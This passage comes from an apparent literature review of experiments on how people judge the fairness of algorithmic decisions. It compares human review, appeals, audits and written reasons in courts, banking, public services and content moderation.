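Chen and colleagues examined the same question for courts in two experiments with 7,651 participants, published in July 2026 in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions even when the review was minimal, and the researchers describe participants as insensitive to how intensive it was.

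Chen and colleagues varied how closely the judge reviewed cases, according to their abstract for a September 2025 seminar. The judge conducted either a thorough or a brief review, both in courts that used an algorithm and in courts that did not. A fully automated court was the fifth version. By then, they had more than 4,800 observations.

In both sets of results, an official who does little can bring ratings close to those for human decisions. The results differ on whether ratings rise further when the official does more. Differences between research groups are unlikely to explain this, since Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also co-authored the court experiments. That overlap also means the shared finding has not been independently replicated across the two sets.

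Chance is also an unlikely explanation. In the earlier study, high involvement scored 0.36 points above low involvement, or about 0.23 standard deviations. If 4,800 different people were spread evenly over the five court versions, each version had 960 people, and a comparison between two versions would detect a difference of that size more than 99% of the time. Any advantage a thorough judge had over a brief one was therefore probably smaller than the one officials had in the earlier study. The same comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, so it could still miss an effect equal to a small part of the fairness gap.

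The descriptions offer a better explanation. A judge who reviews cases briefly still looks at each one, whereas the low-involvement police officer leaves most cases entirely to the algorithm. People may care much more about whether someone looks at a case than about how long they look. That would explain why brief review closed the gap in court and why low involvement fell short of high involvement in the earlier study.

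The studies also use different human benchmarks. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's official always analyses the material in depth when working alone, but some of the human judges in the court experiments conducted only a brief review. A hybrid judge who spends little time on a case would more easily match a hasty human judge than a careful one. If the benchmark combined hasty and careful judges, the gap between hybrid and human judges would also be easier to close than in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study.

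The reviewer's office may also matter. Participants might assume that a judge who signs a ruling knows the law and takes responsibility for the result, however short the review. They may be less willing to assume this of a police or immigration officer. This explanation would be more convincing if participants still respected a judge who did no independent work.

### Judges who defer entirely

In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) varied how much a judge relied on an AI tool. They recruited 1,800 US residents through Prolific, in equal groups of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about bail and half about sentencing. The judge made the decision in every version, but relied on expertise alone, combined expertise with the tool, or relied fully on the tool.

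| How the judge decides | Legitimacy (1 to 5) | Procedural justice (1 to 5) | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise alone | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| AI tool and expertise | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI tool alone | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

The difference between each row of the table and the next is statistically significant. A judge's title therefore did not fully protect the decision from criticism when participants knew the judge had handed the work to a machine.

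The differences on the two five-point scales look small, partly because most of the questions were about judges in general. Only one of the seven legitimacy questions was about the process in the description, and only one of the four procedural justice questions was about the case. The other six legitimacy questions were about views such as whether "Judges are fair and impartial", which a single fictional judge is unlikely to change much.

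The word score comes closer than the legitimacy scale to measuring what participants thought of the particular judge. Participants picked the words on a list that matched the description, and the first author scored positive words as 1, neutral words as 0 and negative words as −1. The judge who relied fully on the tool scored about 0.8 standard deviations below the one who combined it with expertise, while the gap on the legitimacy scale was about 0.2. The word score depends on one researcher's classification, but a few debatable choices are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

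These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues if people set a low threshold for acceptable review. A brief review may meet that threshold, while an open admission that the judge relies fully on the software does not. Fine and colleagues cannot show how much of the fairness gap a deferring judge closes, because they did not test a version in which software decides alone. Participants might still have preferred the deferring judge to an automated court.

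The experiments conflict more directly on how people rate a careful official who starts to use an algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated the official with an algorithm above the official alone, while Fine and colleagues found that using one made judges seem somewhat less legitimate. The wording may again explain the difference. The high-involvement official promises a full second analysis in every case, whereas the judge who uses both AI and expertise makes no such promise. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite a study by Simmons (2018), in which 600 participants saw no difference in fairness between bail decisions made with and without a computer program. The evidence doesn't show that adding an algorithm to a judge's work consistently raises or lowers ratings.

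### Differences by race and politics

The average effect of a reviewer may not apply to the people with the most reason to worry about a court. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding a human judge closed the whole fairness gap among White and conservative participants but only part of it among Black liberals. In their earlier abstract, they also report that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones.

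These findings are consistent because one concerns the size of the gap and the other the share of it that a reviewer closes. In an invented example, White participants rate a human judge at 5.0, an algorithm at 4.4 and a hybrid procedure at 5.0, while Black liberals rate them at 4.6, 4.3 and 4.4. The gap between the judge and the algorithm is half as large for Black liberals, but the reviewer closes only a third of it, while closing the whole gap for White participants.

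Distrust of human judges could explain the smaller gap. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults believed that the courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than White people. Someone with that view has less reason to prefer a judge to a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force employed too few Black officers.

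Distrust alone does not explain why a hybrid procedure would score below a human judge. Participants may expect faults from both decision-makers, with the algorithm treating Black defendants as riskier and the judge departing selectively from its recommendation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite laboratory evidence from Green and Chen (2019) that people using a bail algorithm were more likely to deviate from it to the disadvantage of Black defendants. It is unknown whether participants had this in mind. Black liberals are also a small subgroup of most US samples, so estimates for them are less precise. A complete effect in one group and a partial effect in another do not show that the groups differ unless a direct comparison of the two effects supports it.

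Fine and colleagues report that Black participants saw more fairness in AI-assisted decisions than White and Hispanic participants did, but their tests do not support this as a general conclusion. Black participants gave somewhat higher legitimacy ratings on average across all three versions, including the one in which the judge used no AI. The effect of the judge's method did not differ significantly by race for legitimacy (p = .183), procedural justice (p = .087) or the word score (p = .401). For procedural justice, how the effect of method varied by race depended on whether the case concerned bail or sentencing (p < .001), so any single statement covering both should be treated with caution.

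They also found that participants who believed judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was stronger among Black participants than among White participants. They did not vary how much the judge trusted the tool, so the link may only mean that people who trust AI assume judges do too.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a similar difference in overall ratings. Black participants rated the procedures' accuracy at 5.65 on average, compared with 4.75 among everyone else, and they also rated the machine alone more highly, at 5.34 against 4.68. Republicans gave higher fairness ratings than Democrats, while women and older participants gave lower ones. These differences show that some groups give higher ratings in general, not that any group responds more strongly to a reviewer's work. The main evidence for a stronger response comes from the court experiments.

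### A percentage for the human share

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, came closer to varying human involvement by measured amounts. In December 2019, they ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant chose between pairs of systems for processing work visas, then between pairs for processing residents' parking permits. Humans made 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the decision, and the algorithm made the rest. The systems also varied in accuracy, cost, transparency and the right of appeal, among other features.

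None of the systems was fully human. In the most automated one, the algorithm made the whole decision, but the description still included the line "An administrator processes the application". This baseline therefore resembles nominal review more than full automation, since a person handles the file without affecting the result.

For visas, participants were more likely to choose a system with a 75% human share than one with none. For parking permits, preferences depended on how much discretion officials had. Half of the participants read that the local government issues permits according to location and has "limited discretion", and they also preferred the largest human share. The other half read that permits depend on need and caring responsibilities and that officials have "a large amount of discretion", and they preferred to cap the human share at 25%.

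The last result is surprising, because need and caring responsibilities seem to require more human judgment than an address does. In other experiments, people preferred human decision-makers most strongly for tasks that were hard to standardize. Participants may have feared favoritism when a local official could freely decide who deserved a parking space, or they may not have wanted to explain their family circumstances to an official. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the two versions differed in the grounds for issuing a permit as well as in the amount of discretion. It does show that people do not always want a person with wide discretion to make more of the decision.

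Human involvement mattered much less to participants' choices than the system's cost and accuracy. It mattered even less when they rated fairness on a seven-point scale. A 75% human share raised the rating slightly for visas and had no detectable effect for either kind of parking permit. People may want human involvement in a system for reasons other than procedural fairness.

Horvath and colleagues also predicted that greater human involvement would make people more tolerant of inaccurate, expensive or opaque systems, but they found little evidence for this. If participants had seen the administrator mainly as someone who catches errors, they should have valued human involvement more when the algorithm was right 80% of the time than when it was right 99%. Perhaps they valued the administrator for another reason, or perhaps seeing accuracy as a percentage did not make them think about checking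 for errors.

The percentages are hard to interpret because "75% of the decision" could mean that the algorithm settles three applications in four, carries three-quarters of the weight in each application, or completes most of the steps before a person takes over. None of these measures how often the reviewer overrides the algorithm, since an administrator could do three-quarters of the work on every file and never disagree with it.

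### Time, authority and overrides

No experiment appears to have given participants a reviewer's override rate, the minutes spent on each case or a numerical limit on the reviewer's authority. Researchers have instead described the review with words such as "usually", "brief" and "fully". A participant who reads that a judge conducts a brief review might imagine twenty minutes or twenty seconds. If most people imagine twenty minutes, their approval of brief review is weak evidence of how they would react to a much shorter one.

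The closest evidence on limited authority is a survey of 269 people in Lithuania, including many lawyers and people with experience of court (Barysė and Sarel, 2023, *Algorithms in the court*). Respondents chose the level of automation they thought would best ensure a fair verdict at each of four stages, from gathering information to carrying out the decision. At the last stage, the lowest level above fully manual work lets the computer act only after a person approves. The next level gives the person a "restricted time to veto", and a higher one allows an override only after the computer has acted.

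Barysė and Sarel's respondents favored more automation for gathering information than for any later stage, where they leaned toward low levels. Lawyers were more reluctant than others to automate carrying out decisions. In Baum and Laux's terms, respondents leaned toward a person who acts as a gate over one who acts as a switch. However, Barysė and Sarel asked volunteers for opinions about abstract options, did not randomly assign descriptions, and did not state how long the restricted time was.

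A direct experiment could reuse the example of Maya's bank and vary what participants know about its loan officers. Suppose the software makes recommendations on 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. Each participant would read one of the following versions, all with invented figures.

| What the officers do | Time per file | Recommendations changed | Errors corrected | New errors made | Wrong decisions |
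|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the software decides | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Sign every recommendation | 5 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Study files without improving accuracy | 15 minutes | 40 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Study files and correct errors | 15 minutes | 40 | 38 | 2 | 64 |

If participants rate the officers who only sign above the software alone, they are rewarding a human presence that changes nothing. The bank whose officers study the files without improving accuracy makes 100 wrong decisions, as does the bank whose officers only sign, so participants who prefer the first bank value attention or independence for its own sake. The two groups of officers who spend 15 minutes have the same override rate, so comparing them would show how much people reward protection from error.

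A fifth version would state the software's error rate and add only that an officer makes the final decision, which is roughly what a real applicant might learn. If this officer scored as well as the one who corrects errors, participants would be giving the bank credit for work they had not been told about. In a sixth version, officers would use no software and also make 100 wrong decisions, which would give a human benchmark of equal accuracy.

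The experiment would need to be large, because its most important result might be that two versions receive the same rating. If ratings vary as much as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed, researchers would need about 1,030 people per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 0.2 points when the true difference is zero. Six versions would require about 6,200 people, which is fewer than Chen and colleagues recruited for their two experiments.

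The researchers could then tell participants in the fifth version how the officers work and ask for a second rating. A random half would learn that the officers spend five seconds and change nothing, and the other half would learn that they spend 15 minutes and correct 38 errors. The difference between the two halves would measure how far acceptance of an unexplained human decision depends on what the human does.

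The reviewer's authority needs a separate test, because a reviewer may make few changes by choice or because the employer forbids more. All participants could read that officers at a bank changed 10 of 1,000 recommendations, each time to correct an error. One group would also read that the officers were free to change any recommendation, and the other that the bank allowed at most 10 changes. Since the work and the results would be identical, any difference in ratings would reflect how much people value the officers' freedom to decide differently.

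## Experiments on appeals, reasons and other safeguards

A bank that lets software refuse loans can still have an officer review a refusal if the applicant objects, which costs much less than having an officer review every application. The bank could also adopt safeguards that don't need a person to sign off on each decision, such as telling applicants that software decided, paying an outside firm to audit the software, or explaining refusals. If one of these raises perceived legitimacy as much as a human reviewer does, people's approval of human review may not depend on having a person make the final decision.

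### Appeals, audits and notices in company decisions

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, used the method from their study of public decisions to study decisions by companies. They ran nine surveys on Mechanical Turk, each with 384 to 538 US workers. The surveys described decisions about which advertisements a person sees online, which songs a music service suggests, whether a platform removes someone's video, whom a company hires and which insurance claims an insurer pays. Participants again rated legitimacy on a slider from −100 to +100.

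In four of the surveys, each description ended with one of five safeguards. The weakest was a notice that a computer program had made the decision. The others were an assessment of the system's impact, a yearly audit for bias by an outside firm, a professional hired to oversee the decision, and the right to appeal to a review board. Some surveys also gave the outcome, such as whether the applicant got the job, and some gave part of the basis for the decision, which could be the person's online activity, their race or the day of the week.

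The table gives each safeguard's rating relative to notice, in slider points. An asterisk marks a difference that is significant at the 5% level.

| Safeguard | Neither outcome nor basis stated | Outcome stated | Basis stated | Both stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5* | +8.3* | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Yearly outside audit | −3.0* | +3.0* | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Professional overseer | −6.5* | −0.4 | −2.8 | +0.3 |
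| Impact assessment | −6.6* | −4.6* | −1.8 | −2.0 |

Martin and Waldman predicted that stronger safeguards would increase legitimacy, but only the appeal clearly did. Even its largest effect, 8.3 points, was about 4% of the slider's length. They call it an appeal to a human decision-maker, but the description participants read mentioned only a "review board", so participants had to infer that the board was made up of people.

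An appeal improved ratings mainly when the outcome was bad. Martin and Waldman report that it raised the average rating of decisions with bad outcomes from −4 to 18, and of decisions with good outcomes only from 33 to 36. The 22-point rise probably overstates the appeal's effect, because it appears to compare two separate surveys, one without safeguards and one in which every description included one. Within the second survey, participants rated decisions with an appeal 8.3 points higher than those with notice, across good and bad outcomes combined. If the appeal made no difference after good outcomes, its advantage over notice after bad ones was about 17 points. Even with an appeal, participants rated decisions with bad outcomes well below those with good ones.

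Notice is also a weak point of comparison. When the descriptions stated neither outcome nor basis, decisions with no safeguard averaged 25.5, while those with one of the five safeguards averaged 18.6. Mentioning a safeguard may have reminded participants that something could go wrong. If the five safeguards appeared equally often, decisions with an appeal averaged about 25, which is no better than decisions with no safeguard. These figures are only a rough guide because they also come from separate groups of people, but they suggest that an appeal adds little until participants know that a decision has gone against someone.

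### An overseer who added nothing

The result for the overseer is harder to explain. In their study of public decisions, the same two researchers found that legitimacy was 11 points higher with a hired professional than with notification. In this study, which described the professional in almost the same words, legitimacy was never significantly higher with the professional than with notification, and was once significantly lower.

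The tasks may account for part of this. Oversight of public decisions helped most with parole and policing and hardly at all with potholes, and few people would expect a professional to review a music playlist. But the company surveys also covered hiring and insurance claims, and the regressions estimate a single overseer effect for all the decisions combined. Participants may also have suspected the company's motives. A policyholder can use an appeal herself, but oversight by a professional whom the insurer hires and pays gives her no action to take. Martin and Waldman similarly suggest that the other procedures lack the strong guarantee of fairness that people associate with a right to appeal.

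The human-AI gap that safeguards could close was also small. When descriptions stated both the outcome and the basis for the decision but no safeguard, participants rated decisions by humans −17.1 on average and decisions by a program −20.7, a difference of under 2% of the slider's range. On average, they thought both were illegitimate.

Those low averages come largely from descriptions in which race or the day of the week had influenced the decision. An appeal raised the average rating of decisions based partly on the day of the week from −21.9 to −13.1. For decisions based partly on race, the change from −34.1 to −31.9 was not significant. The chance of an appeal did not make participants accept a criterion they considered wrong. It could do so only if people never learned the criterion, as is usual when a refusal letter doesn't mention it.

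### When people write the appeal themselves

In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran an online experiment on unfavorable decisions by a social media platform's automated moderation. They compared several forms of appeal with having none and found that no form improved perceived fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or participants' sense of control.

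The two studies may disagree because the effect is small. Martin and Waldman's survey with stated outcomes collected 15,000 ratings from people who each read 30 descriptions, enough to easily detect a difference of 4% of the scale. An experiment without so many repeated comparisons could miss it. The outcome cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies included unfavorable decisions. Martin and Waldman's appeal helped most after such decisions, so on that basis Vaccaro and colleagues should have found a larger effect.

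The setting is another possible explanation. In their written appeals, participants objected to the particular decision, the platform's goal of moderating content, the use of automation and inconsistency across the whole system. An appeal officer who reapplies the same rules can correct a mistake in applying them but cannot resolve an objection to the rules themselves. Martin and Waldman's result for race is consistent with this, since the appeal also did not help when participants objected to the basis of the decision. A loan refusal is more likely to depend on a factual error that an appeal can correct, such as a misread income.

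The experiments also differed in what participants did. Martin and Waldman's participants read one sentence about a review board and could imagine that it was prompt and open-minded. In the experiment about Kim's loan, too, people only read about the chance to contest the result, and this strongly improved their ratings of the procedure. Participants in the moderation experiment wrote appeals, which takes effort and may make the platform's power more obvious. The theory of voice predicts this pattern if writing to a platform does not make people feel that anyone has listened. An organization may gain legitimacy more easily by offering an appeal than by having people use it.

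This explanation is a conjecture, because the studies also differ in their measures and samples. To test it, researchers could give all participants the same option to appeal, have a random half write an appeal, and then vary whether it succeeds.

### Who hears the appeal

In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked what kind of review people would want after an algorithm made a decision that significantly affected them. Their conjoint experiment varied the reviewer, how the review took place and how long it lasted. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In a separate survey, they judged human review with participation the fairest process.

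These preferences conflict in practice, because an officer who listens to each applicant will take longer than software that rechecks the file. The conjoint experiment was also narrower than the two experiments on appeals. Every option in it was a review, so the results show which review people would choose but not how much more legitimate a decision becomes when a review is available. Part of the attraction of human review may be strategic. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that people see human reviewers as easier to influence.

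Perceived legitimacy also depends on which humans decide. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a "digital jury" of ordinary users. Each was presented as making the original decision rather than reviewing an appeal.

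Participants considered the expert panel more legitimate than either the algorithm or the jury, although earlier work gave reasons to expect the jury to do best, since it is independent of the company and represents its users. A preference for human decision-makers would not by itself explain this result, because thejury is also human. Participants valued expertise even when they did not really know what it consisted of, so a platform could gain legitimacy by calling its reviewers "experts" without telling users what they know.

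In their comments, participants also preferred groups to individuals. This may help explain the results of the company surveys, in which the appeal went to a board while the overseer was a single professional. People might therefore rate appeals to a board differently from appeals to one person, but Martin and Waldman did not test this.

How legitimate participants found a moderation decision depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who made it. The company surveys show the same order of importance. When the descriptions stated only the decision and its outcome, a bad outcome lowered ratings by 44 points, about five times the largest advantage an appeal had over notice. A safeguard that doesn't change a bad outcome has to counter this larger effect.

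### Reasons in a refusal letter

An organization can explain a refusal in the letter that announces it, without involving a reviewer. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how far explanations narrow the fairness gap between human and automated decisions. Their discussion paper, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, was later revised for the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. They recruited 4,250 people to match the German population aged 18 to 69 on age, gender and education. Each person read three cases, in which an Afghan asylum seeker asked to move to a reception center near his sister, a mother applied for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applied for a master's program in psychology.

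One version of the authority's letter had a human signature. The other was unsigned and opened with a statement that the decision was fully automated. The signed letter did not describe how the official had worked, so the experiment closely resembles Maya's situation.

The letters also differed in how much they explained. In the daycare case, the shortest one told the mother only that the authority could not offer her a place. A second added that allocation followed "the applicable regulations", without explaining them. A third gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the centers she had chosen. The two fullest letters gave this rule and applied it to her case. One gave a causal reason, that her chosen centers had no free places. The other gave a counterfactual, that she could have received an offer if she had considered centers farther from home.

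Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the applicant was treated, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two answers. The following estimates come from a regression over all three cases.

| Explanation in the letter | Gain for signed letters | Gain for automated letters | Remaining human-AI fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
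| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rule and causal reason | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Rule and counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Individual reasons helped both kinds of letter but helped the automated ones more, which narrowed the gap by roughly two-thirds. The remaining gap was statistically significant when the reason was counterfactual (p = .021) and borderline when it was causal (p = .059).

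Henning and Langenbach describe the gap as effectively closed in the refugee and university cases. That is convincing for the university case, where individual reasons left a gap of less than a tenth of a point. In the refugee case, the remaining gaps of 0.18 and 0.22 are about as large as those in the pooled data, but they are not statistically significant because a single case provides less evidence. In the daycare case, clear gaps of 0.26 and 0.36 remained.

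The two kinds of individual reason did equally well overall, except in the daycare case, where participants preferred the causal reason. The counterfactual reason was that the mother would have done better to look farther from home. She may have had good reason not to, and participants may have read the explanation as a reproach.

### Reasons compared with a reviewer

In this experiment, a signed letter with no explanation scored 0.58 points above an automated letter with none. Adding an individual reason to the automated letter raised its rating by 1.10 or 1.21 points, about twice as much. An automated refusal with a causal reason therefore scored about 0.64 points higher than a signed refusal without one.

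Reasons also compare well with the reviewers in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, who raised fairness ratings above the machine's by 0.20 points with low involvement and 0.56 with high involvement. Both experiments used a seven-point scale, but Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's American participants rated general procedures without knowing any outcome, while the German participants read refusals. A refusal with no explanation is an unusually poor starting point, but even compared with the automated letter that stated the general rule, individual reasons added 0.63 to 0.74 points. This is slightly more than the highly involved reviewer added, although a difference this small means little between such different studies.

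The ranking reverses when the safeguards are compared by the share of the gap they close. Individual reasons closed about two-thirds of it, the low-involvement official closed about 80%, and in the court experiments of Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), even minimal review closed all of it. Reasons do worse on this measure because they also improve the human procedure, which is the benchmark. For an authority that already explains all its decisions, the remaining gap measures how much perceived fairness it would lose by automating them. An authority that currently sends signed letters without explanations could expect higher ratings if it automated them and added reasons.

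Reasons, like a nominal reviewer, can reassure people without informing them. The empty reference to "applicable regulations" raised ratings by 0.30 to 0.40 points. Among signed letters in the university case, it scored higher than the actual admission rule and about as high as the individual reasons. That rule was much longer than the rules in the other cases, and Henning and Langenbach suggest that it may have given readers too much to take in.

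However, the recipient of an individual reason can check it. The mother can call the daycare centers and ask whether they have a free place, but she cannot tell from a signature how carefully the official read her application. The participants could not check anything, so they would presumably have rated a false reason the same as a true one.

Such reasons may also be hard to supply in real systems. Henning and Langenbach used decisions with clear criteria that led directly to the result, and they leave open how reasons would work where an official has discretion. Complex machine-learning models rely on correlations, so their developers often cannot give a causal reason for an output. A counterfactual is easier to produce, but the same refusal may have many true ones. Someone must choose which one to give, and the applicant may be unable to act on it.

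Two experiments give little support to the idea that an organization gains most by offering both explanations and human review. The experiment about Kim's loan varied both and found a benefit from explanations but none from human oversight. In a later experiment, reported in *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making*, Merz, Shollo and Hopf (2026) asked 224 people online about ethically sensitive decisions made by a human, an AI system or a combination of the two. Participants rated the combination lower in procedural justice than either one alone. Explanations improved ratings somewhat for all three, but not enough to make up for the combination's lower rating.

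This result contradicts most of the experiments on human final decision-makers, in which hybrid procedures scored about as well as human ones, or at least no worse than software. Merz and colleagues attribute most of the difference to perceived benevolence, or how much participants thought the decision-maker cared about the person affected. They also suggest that people feel uneasy when they cannot tell which part of a decision came from the human. This unease could arise in ethically sensitive cases even if it does not arise with loans. However, the sample is small. If each participant judged only one type of decision-maker, about 75 people judged each type. Significant differences between groups of that size tend to overstate the true effect.

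## What people believe a human reviewer contributes

People may want a human reviewer to care about the person affected. They may also expect the reviewer to catch the software's errors, consider circumstances missing from the data, listen to an argument, or answer for the decision. It matters which of these beliefs leads people to approve of human review, because some are false when the reviewer only signs the decision.

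Researchers use interviews and experiments to study what people believe a human reviewer contributes. In interviews, people explain why they want a human involved, but they don't always know what shapes their judgments.

In an experiment, researchers can use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in perceived fairness between a judge and an algorithm is linked to perceived accuracy. Suppose participants who read about a judge give fairness ratings 0.6 points higher than those who read about an algorithm, and think the judge is right 10 percentage points more often. Suppose also that, among participants who read the same description, each extra percentage point of perceived accuracy is associated with a fairness rating 0.02 points higher. The analysis would then attribute 0.2 points (10 × 0.02), or a third of the fairness gap, to perceived accuracy.

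Random assignment can show that the description lowered perceived accuracy, but not that perceived accuracy affected the fairness ratings. Distrust of courts, for example, could lead someone to think a judge is both inaccurate and unfair.

### Catching errors

The robot-court experiments by Chen and colleagues give the most detailed estimates. In March 2021, the researchers ran a second experiment with 5,086 Americans, using only the bail case. Participants rated the human judge's procedure 0.578 points fairer than the algorithm's. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap each of four beliefs accounted for.

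| Belief | Share of the fairness gap |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker is usually correct | 29.3% |
| The decision-maker considered all relevant facts | 27.3% |
| The decision-maker understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments | 2.0% |

If the shares can be added, the four beliefs account for about 71% of the gap. The confidence intervals for accuracy and thoroughness overlap heavily, so it is unclear which matters more, but both clearly account for more than understanding or voice.

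The descriptions called both the algorithm and the judge very accurate, so participants who thought the algorithm less accurate were discounting what they had been told. Chen and colleagues suggest the gap may shrink or even reverse as evidence of algorithms' accuracy accumulates. Their participants' reaction suggests that simply telling people an algorithm is accurate won't be enough, although published error rates might be more convincing.

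The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities, which they had measured before anyone read the story. But participants rated fairness first, so a general liking for the procedure may have influenced their later answers, as in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. In that experiment, perceived accuracy did not significantly explain the machine's lower rating.

The robot-court experiments are also limited because they compared a judge with an algorithm and included no reviewer. Someone might think a judge is more accurate than software but still expect a judge who sees the software's recommendation to defer to it.

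In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) directly studied people's beliefs about human reviewers. Their example was a system that Amsterdam designed, but did not deploy, to estimate the probability that a reported home is an illegal holiday rental. In the summer of 2023, they interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Thirteen praised AI's capacity to process data, while seven pointed out that it makes mistakes. Eight said civil servants could correct its errors. One wanted a human to check because "databases can be outdated".

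The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 people on Prolific, each of whom read about one way of detecting illegal rentals. In the automated version, the AI's output triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the hybrid version, a civil servant evaluated the output and used their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability much higher in the hybrid version, and the difference between versions accounted for about 32% of the variation in these ratings. They also rated the hybrid procedure about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

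That is a large effect for an experiment where each person read one description. Oversight had made no difference in the earlier loan experiment led by the same first author. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the new result differs partly because the civil servant decides every case.

The ability ratings combine questions about processing data and adapting to changing conditions. A high score could therefore reflect perceived flexibility as much as accuracy, so the ratings do not isolate the belief that reviewers catch errors.

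The mediation analysis also cannot separate perceived ability from perceived integrity, the belief that a decision-maker follows acceptable principles. The total difference in fairness is 1.25 points. When the two are analysed separately, ability appears to account for 1.40 points, more than the whole difference, and integrity for 1.23. The two estimates therefore probably include much of the same effect. Participants who thought the procedure was fairer also thought better of the decision-maker in general, and it is hard to tell which opinion came first.

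### Considering what the data leave out

Maya's bank knows that she missed a payment, but its software may have no way of detecting that she was in hospital for an operation that week. Maya may want an officer to take the operation into account, even if the officer processes figures less accurately than the software.

In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) found this view of AI among members of the public. In late 2019, researchers from Google and the market research firm Ipsos held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. After an hour's introduction to AI, participants discussed how organizations should choose among systems for tasks such as screening job applicants and scoring credit. The systems differed mainly in their accuracy and in whether they offered an explanation, an appeal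 or oversight.

Participants thought AI performed mechanical tasks well but followed rigid criteria and could not make most subjective or morally complex judgments. The researchers introduce the term "negotiability" for the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system, which they thought automation reduced. For example, an officer might accept a hospital letter as an explanation for a missed payment.

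A related objection is that software judges people by how others have behaved. Binns and colleagues (2018) used the complaint "It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage" as the title of their study of perceived justice. According to Yurrita and colleagues, their participants found automated decisions impersonal and dehumanizing, and thought it unacceptable to base them on statistical inference. A bank could meet the objection about missing data by adding medical information to its software, but that would not satisfy someone who objects to being refused a loan because similar people failed to repay theirs.

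The holiday-rental interviews contain both objections. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same 21 interviews, reports what people would want if they contested a decision. The interviewers showed each owner a letter stating that the city had found their home to be an illegal rental and could fine them up to €21,750. They also showed each owner a list of features that had raised the estimated risk, such as the street and an anonymous report about the home.

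Owners generally wanted a human to review their objection. They thought a human could deal with grey areas and answer unusual questions, and that an AI reviewer could not change the result. One owner found the list useless and wanted to know which rule they had actually broken: "There has to be a concrete reasoning behind it, just give me that reasoning."

If this belief explains the human-AI fairness gap, the gap should be wider when a case calls for more individual judgment. Chen and colleagues could check this in their first experiment. John's refund depended on whether a camera had a smudge, his bail on predictions about his behavior, and his sentence partly on his character and personal stress. The human judge's advantage was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence.

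The pattern fits the belief, but the differences are not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a sentencing gap up to about 0.65 points wider than the refund gap or up to 0.25 points narrower. The researchers take the result as evidence that the gap is consistent across cases, but the experiment was too small to rule out an important difference. Participants who believed that the judge considered all relevant facts may also have had in mind circumstances that they thought an algorithm would miss.

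People's view of AI as rigid may be changing. The workshops took place three years before conversational chatbots became widely available. In the 2023 interviews, six of the 21 owners still said that AI could not account for context or let people discuss and argue. But the system they were discussing only estimated a risk, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would view an AI reviewer that could discuss their case with them.

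### Being open to persuasion

People may prefer a human because they think they can influence one. Lyons and colleagues link this preference to a desire for control over the process as a way to improve the chances of a favorable outcome.

In an online study, people who wanted more control over their lives in general had a stronger preference for human over algorithmic review. The study also found that interaction with a reviewer mattered because it let people exert influence and ensured understanding.

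These results support the theory but don't prove it, because the researchers could not assign people a desire for control, and people who want more control may differ in other ways that make them prefer a human. Wanting to be understood is a separate reason for talking to a reviewer. An applicant may want to be sure that the officer understands her situation even if she doubts that it will change the result.

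There is similar evidence from hiring. Yurrita and colleagues cite research on algorithmic recruitment by Fumagalli, Rezaei and Salomons (2022) for the claim that people prefer humans because humans seem easier to convince.

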